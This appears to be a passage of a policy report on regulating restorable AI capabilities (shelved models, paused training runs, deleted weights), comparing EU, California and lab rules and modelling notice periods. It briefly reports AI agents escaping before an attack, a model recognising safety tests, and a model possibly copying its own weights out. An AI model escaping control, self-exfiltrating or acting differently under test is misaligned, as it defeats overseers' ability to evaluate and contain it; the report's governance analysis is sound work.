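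If the developer deletes the weights and keeps the code and data, almost all duties for that model end. The EU code requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of a released model's architecture for at least ten years, which preserves part of the information needed to rebuild the model. The thresholds would apply again if the developer began to retrain it. In the retraining example, regulators would then have at most about ten weeks before the main run finished.

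The table assumes that the model is above the relevant computing and capability thresholds unless it states otherwise.

| Rule | Shelved model | Stopped training run | Version without safeguards, kept in-house | Deleted weights, recipe kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Protect the weights; find the risk acceptable before use or release. Unclear if the developer will never sell it in the EU | Notify the Commission; find the risk acceptable before continuing. Unclear if the developer has no plan to sell it in the EU | Protect the weights. Unclear how far the Act covers purely internal use | No security duty; keep records if the model was on the market |
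| California's SB 53 | Follow a published security plan; report assessed risks from any internal use | Developer covered from the start, checkpoint only above 10²⁶ calculations; no condition for restarting | Follow the security plan; report assessed risks from internal use | None for that model |
| Anthropic's policy | Maintain security; publish a risk analysis only if staff use the model and it is significantly riskier | Delay only in the cases tied to competitors | Risk analysis if significantly riskier. Unclear for limited use in tests | None |
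| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Security controls at High; development safeguards at Critical | Safeguards before continuing at Critical | Security controls at High. Unclear which internal uses need more | None |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Security that matches the capability | Unclear | Review before large-scale use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. Otherwise unclear | None |

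## Whether restorable AI capabilities should count

The main AI laws let a developer restart a training run or bring back a shelved model without telling anyone first. The case for changing this rests on four premises. Writers on AI pauses argue for them separately, and this report's author combines them here.

1. The danger from a capability depends on what its holder can put to use before others can respond.
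2. Some paused or withheld capabilities return faster than others can respond.
3. Their holders may have reason to restore them.
4. A rule can identify these capabilities and check on them at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true of a capability, a rule that ignores it until somebody uses it will take effect too late. Counting a capability means giving whoever holds it some duty, from filing a short declaration to deleting it. The premises can be true of only some capabilities, so the argument could justify counting a shelved model but not every idle chip.

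### Harm from a model in storage

A model harms nobody while it sits unused on a disk, so regulators could wait until someone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a school of thought that would regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to experiment. On this view, regulators have no reason to be concerned with a shelved model.

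A developer can use a model it has never released. Roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped before the Hugging Face attack, and about 95 per cent of them ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A rule that applied only from release would have missed nearly all of them.

Someone who steals a stored model can also use it. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström worries that outsiders could steal a dangerous model's weights, or that the model or a related one could copy them to outside computers. He thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights, because it might have to break that promise.

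A stored model can also become more dangerous without any further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to get more out of an existing model: give it more computing power for each task, surround it with better software, or supply it with assets that most users can't get. A test result from the day a developer shelved its model may therefore understate what the model could do a year later.

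The objection is correct for a model that nobody runs and nobody can steal. But outsiders cannot tell whether a given model meets those conditions, so a rule should depend first on who uses the model and how well the developer guards it.

### Restoration time against response time

Restoring a paused capability can take anywhere from minutes to months, so one rule cannot treat every pause alike. The time others need to respond also varies. A software company might need six weeks to fix the flaws a new model can find, while a government might need many months to respond to a rival's restart with its own programme.

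Each kind of capability requires comparing how long it takes to restore with how long others need to prepare for it. A finished model that is very good at hacking can clearly be restored before its potential victims are ready. The comparison is less clear for a postponed training run. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Either way, others would lose only a few days to prepare if Anthropic quietly ended the postponement early.

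Lifland estimates a much larger effect from making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. He expects this to delay full automation of that research by about two months. Both estimates come from a very uncertain model of AI progress, but they suggest that a rule should focus more on what developers do with a finished model than on when they start the next training run.

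### Reasons to restore a capability

Developers have commercial reasons to restore capabilities they have withheld. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. It also reports that safety testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, partly because the model could often recognise a test, and that OpenAI released the model anyway.

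A developer could reply that withholding a model shows restraint and does not deserve suspicion. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

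The argument for counting restorable capabilities depends only on the possibility that their holder will restore them, so it doesn't assume bad faith. Most developers that pause a capability say they intend to restore it. Just Security considers Anthropic's choices about one dangerous model reasonable but points out that the next company's choices might not be.

Outsiders also struggle to confirm what a company has done. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the dates of its postponed run. The writer accepts that Anthropic did reschedule something, because one of those documents is the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But nobody outside the company will see the day training starts. If a lawful restart is likely, a regulator has good reason to ask for notice but no reason to impose a penalty.

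### Everything or nothing

Any large data centre could eventually train a dangerous model, so a rule that counts this ability covers the whole industry. But if a rule counts only finished models, a developer can comply by deleting a model and then train it again.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's solution is to regulate the few large companies that build the most powerful systems, whatever models they hold. Amodei would also apply his proposed law only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Within those companies, the rule could cover only models and checkpoints that already exist, have shown a dangerous ability in tests, and could be restored before others are ready. This narrower test is the author's own. It would exclude a data centre that only serves an ordinary chatbot.

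The test leaves out chips and know-how. A government can tolerate this omission at home, because its law applies again as soon as a developer has retrained the model. Two rival governments probably could not accept it between themselves, since retraining might take a large developer only weeks.

Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for monitoring compliance with an international agreement would cost less than ten billion dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A national register of shelved models would not need this hardware.

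Honest information is harder to get. A staff member at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes in Planned Obsolescence that when companies answered METR's questions for a public risk report, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game.

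A regulator can therefore check fairly cheaply how a company protects a model it has declared, but not whether staff are quietly using it.

### Caution, safety research and rivals

A badly designed rule would punish the developers that behave best. Suppose a company has to file reports and accept inspections only if it shelves a model. A competitor that releases a similar model avoids both, and so does one that never tests its model properly, because it has no reason to shelve it. A regulator can prevent this by basing the duties on what the model can do and making them at least as heavy for a released model as for a shelved one. It should also exempt very short pauses, or engineers will hesitate to interrupt a run that looks wrong.

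A duty to give notice also delays developers. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open whether a developer quickly catches up after a pause to where it would have been or only resumes its old pace. If it only resumes its old pace, a month's notice sets it back a month, and managers will hesitate to pause at all.

Some uses of a stored model make AI safer. In their 2023 proposal *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett expect safety research during a pause to be especially valuable because researchers can study a real dangerous model instead of a toy one. They concede that some safety techniques also make models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, with an exemption for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. A regulator could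 limit the computing power used for such research and let an outside evaluator inspect the records, which would make abuse harder without ending the research.

Companies can also object to needing government approval for their experiments. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They want the US government to prepare for a slowdown through steps that would have little downside if the danger proves exaggerated. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how companies might use American courts to challenge limits on AI research. It suggests that rules requiring official approval might violate the constitutional right to a fair procedure. An agency's power to block a restart would be easier to defend legally if the agency published its criteria, worked to a deadline and allowed appeals.

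The hardest problem is that the rule may not bind rivals. Gan tests a restriction much like the waiting period, which makes the leading country wait before using new models for research. If the other country keeps racing, the restriction lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the risk to the world. It slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up with a very capable system of its own.

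Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal. This is only a partial answer, because Gan's model already includes copying and still produces a higher global risk, although his figures are illustrative.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems ready for a shared rule. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development. A duty to declare and guard shelved models avoids most of this problem because it hardly slows the developer and makes the models harder for foreign rivals to steal.

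### Conditions for resuming since 2023

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for several developers to stop and resume together. Under their scheme, testers check each leading model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it and similar models from release, restricts access to similar models already in service, and publishes no related research. Other developers receive a warning and take the same steps. The developer of the failed model then isolates it, finds out why it failed, and adds protections.

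All developers resume once the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer might slightly adjust its model, narrowly pass the test it had just failed, and resume.

The proposal has four versions, which differ in who decides when work may resume. Each developer could decide for itself under public pressure, or developers could decide together under a contract. They could also give the decision to one auditor that tests all their models, or a law could give it to a regulator. Alaga and Schuett thought that the single auditor best balanced usefulness and realism, and that developers should eventually face a legal duty.

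Alaga and Schuett also foresaw how companies might abuse the scheme. A developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Companies could also train models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett did not define the thresholds or say how similar two models must be for both to stop, and they had no practical evidence because nobody had tried the scheme.

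Antitrust law also remains an obstacle. According to Holland & Knight, American courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down as a conspiracy to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that European law may permit carefully structured talks about common safety standards if they don't keep new competitors out. A legal duty to give notice would largely avoid the problem, because each company would deal with the regulator rather than its competitors.

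The pauses of 2026 resembled the voluntary version without the coordination, since each company set its own conditions.

Later proposals give outsiders more say. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a single national project that must present a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough, before each new stage. A board of technical experts empowered by Congress could stop the project from training a new model. In July 2026, American lawmaker Ted Lieu presented a bill that would make AI companies report incidents and plan responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu found it embarrassing that the government had needed an export law to hold back Anthropic's models in June.

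Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further, although it still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He would let the government block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and he would also require the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, a few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

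Some critics think these proposals are too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scorns the 14-day wait, which would add up to only 12 weeks over the six further generations of models he assumes. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to pauses for a different reason. He thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers to control the speed of progress, though he complains that nobody has settled how.

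*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against setting conditions. It says that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve. A developer might then continue much as before, but with official approval. Westover also fears that a check before deployment comes too late.

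This is a serious objection to any condition that amounts to "show that the model is safe". It has less force against narrower conditions that an outsider can check. A regulator could ask whether OpenAI had closed the route its agents used to escape, whether a company had moved its weights to a secure site, or whether software makers had been given six weeks to repair their products. Meeting these conditions would not prove that a model was harmless, but a company would find it harder to misrepresent whether it had met them.

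### Six policies compared

| Policy | What the holder must do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not count | Nothing until use or release | No burden on cautious developers | Others may learn too late |
| Declare and secure | Report the model and who uses it, and protect the weights | Others can prepare, and theft becomes harder | No warning of a restart |
| Notice before resuming | Tell an authority, then wait a fixed time | Time to respond | The same wait for harmless and dangerous restarts |
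| Conditions for resuming | Pass stated tests or complete stated repairs | May make the capability safer | Somebody has to judge |
| Weight by restoration time | Accept heavier duties the sooner the capability could return | Rewards storage that is slow to reverse | People will dispute the estimates |
| Deletion or removal of chips | Destroy the weights or give up computing capacity | Can give the longest delay | Very costly, and hidden copies may remain |

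Notice has a precedent in arms control. START I required a government to give six months' notice before it withdrew, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recalls. A fixed period is easy to write into law, but its length would be wrong for most restarts. Weighting by restoration time addresses this by making the length of the notice depend on how quickly the capability could return:

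notice = response time − restoration time

If restoring a capability takes longer than others need to respond, the holder owes no advance notice, provided that others learn immediately of the decision to restore it. This rule is the author's own. It gives developers a reason to store dangerous models in ways that take a long time to reverse. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights and give part of the key to an outside custodian, who would return it only after a fixed wait.

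Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a way to gradually remove chips that can train new AI models. Factories would stop making them and produce only chips that run approved models. Owners would phase out their older chips as the new ones arrived. The writers think such a pause could last a decade or more without ending the use of existing AI. They would consider keeping some training chips for science under international control. The plan needs several governments and the few companies that make chips and chip-making machines to cooperate, so it suits a treaty much better than a national law about one shelved model.

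### One shelved model from start to finish

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and finds that it can discover serious flaws in widely used software. The developer shelves the model but keeps the weights. In September a competitor launches a strong product, and the developer's managers decide to release the shelved model. The times below are invented, except for the retraining time, which comes from the earlier retraining example.

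- Restoration takes 3 days, for loading the weights and opening access.
- Detection also takes 3 days if no rule applies, because outsiders learn of the release when customers do.
- Response takes 45 days, for software makers to repair the worst flaws. If they learn in March what kind of model is on the shelf, they can do 30 days' worth of this work before September.
- Under the conditions policy, an outside review takes 60 days.
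- If the developer had to delete the model, it needs 72 days to retrain it and 3 to open access. Outsiders notice the training run after 14 days.

The table counts days from the managers' decision and assumes that the developer obeys the rule.

| Policy | Others know of the restart | Others are ready | Model in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not count | Day 3 | Day 48 | Day 3 | 45 days late |
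| Declare and secure | Day 3 | Day 18 | Day 3 | 15 days late |
| 30 days' notice | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 33 | 12 days late |
| Conditions, with a 60-day review | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 63 | 18 days to spare |
| Notice weighted by restoration time (42 days) | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Just in time |
| Deletion | Day 14 | Day 59 | Day 75 | 16 days to spare |

Faster detection alone would not help, because responding takes much longer than restoring the model. Even if outsiders learned of the decision to restore it the moment managers made it, their response would still be 42 days late. Inspectors of a uranium plant may catch a violation in progress, but a rule for shelved models has to make restoration slower or the response faster.

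Combining two of the less burdensome policies achieves both aims. If the developer declares the model in March and gives 30 days' notice in September, software makers are ready on day 15 and the model comes into use on day 33. That leaves 18 days to spare, as many as under the 60-day review, without an official having to decide whether the model is safe. Based on these figures, the author would choose this combination for most shelved models and add conditions only for a model with a known fault or the most dangerous abilities.

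Conditions gain time only if the review takes long enough. If the reviewer approves the model after 10 days, it comes into use on day 13 and software makers are 32 days late. A quick approval could still be right if the developer had made the model harmless in the meantime, for example by reliably blocking its hacking functions.

The advantage of deletion also shrinks over time. If training methods improve for a year at the rate in the earlier example, retraining takes 24 days instead of 72, and others are 32 days late. Limiting the developer to 10,000 chips would stretch this retraining to about 16 months, but would also cripple the rest of the company's business.

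A developer might also break the notice rule. Software makers that had known about the model since March would then be 15 days late. If an evaluator inside the company raised the alarm on day 1, they would still be 13 days late. An outside custodian could prevent this by warning the authority and waiting 15 days before returning the key. The model could then not come into use before day 18, by which time software makers would be ready. This works only if the developer has no other complete copy.

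Requiring notice or setting conditions would not help against thieves who copied the weights in June and began attacks the next day. Good security might stop them, and a declaration in March would at least let software makers finish most of their repairs before the attacks. Deleting the weights in March would leave nothing to steal, but it would also end research on the model.

If the developer's own staff began using the model in April, a rule that required notice only before public release would leave outsiders unaware for five months. The developer should therefore have to give notice when either internal or public use begins, except for limited safety tests on isolated computers.

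The duties should also end at some point. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers several ways to end an agreement, including a fixed date and a period without AI incidents. A period without incidents would be a poor test for a shelved model, because a model that nobody runs causes no incidents. A fixed date is simpler, but the model might still be dangerous on that date. It would be better to end the duties when anyone can download an equally capable model, since theft or a hasty release would then add little danger.
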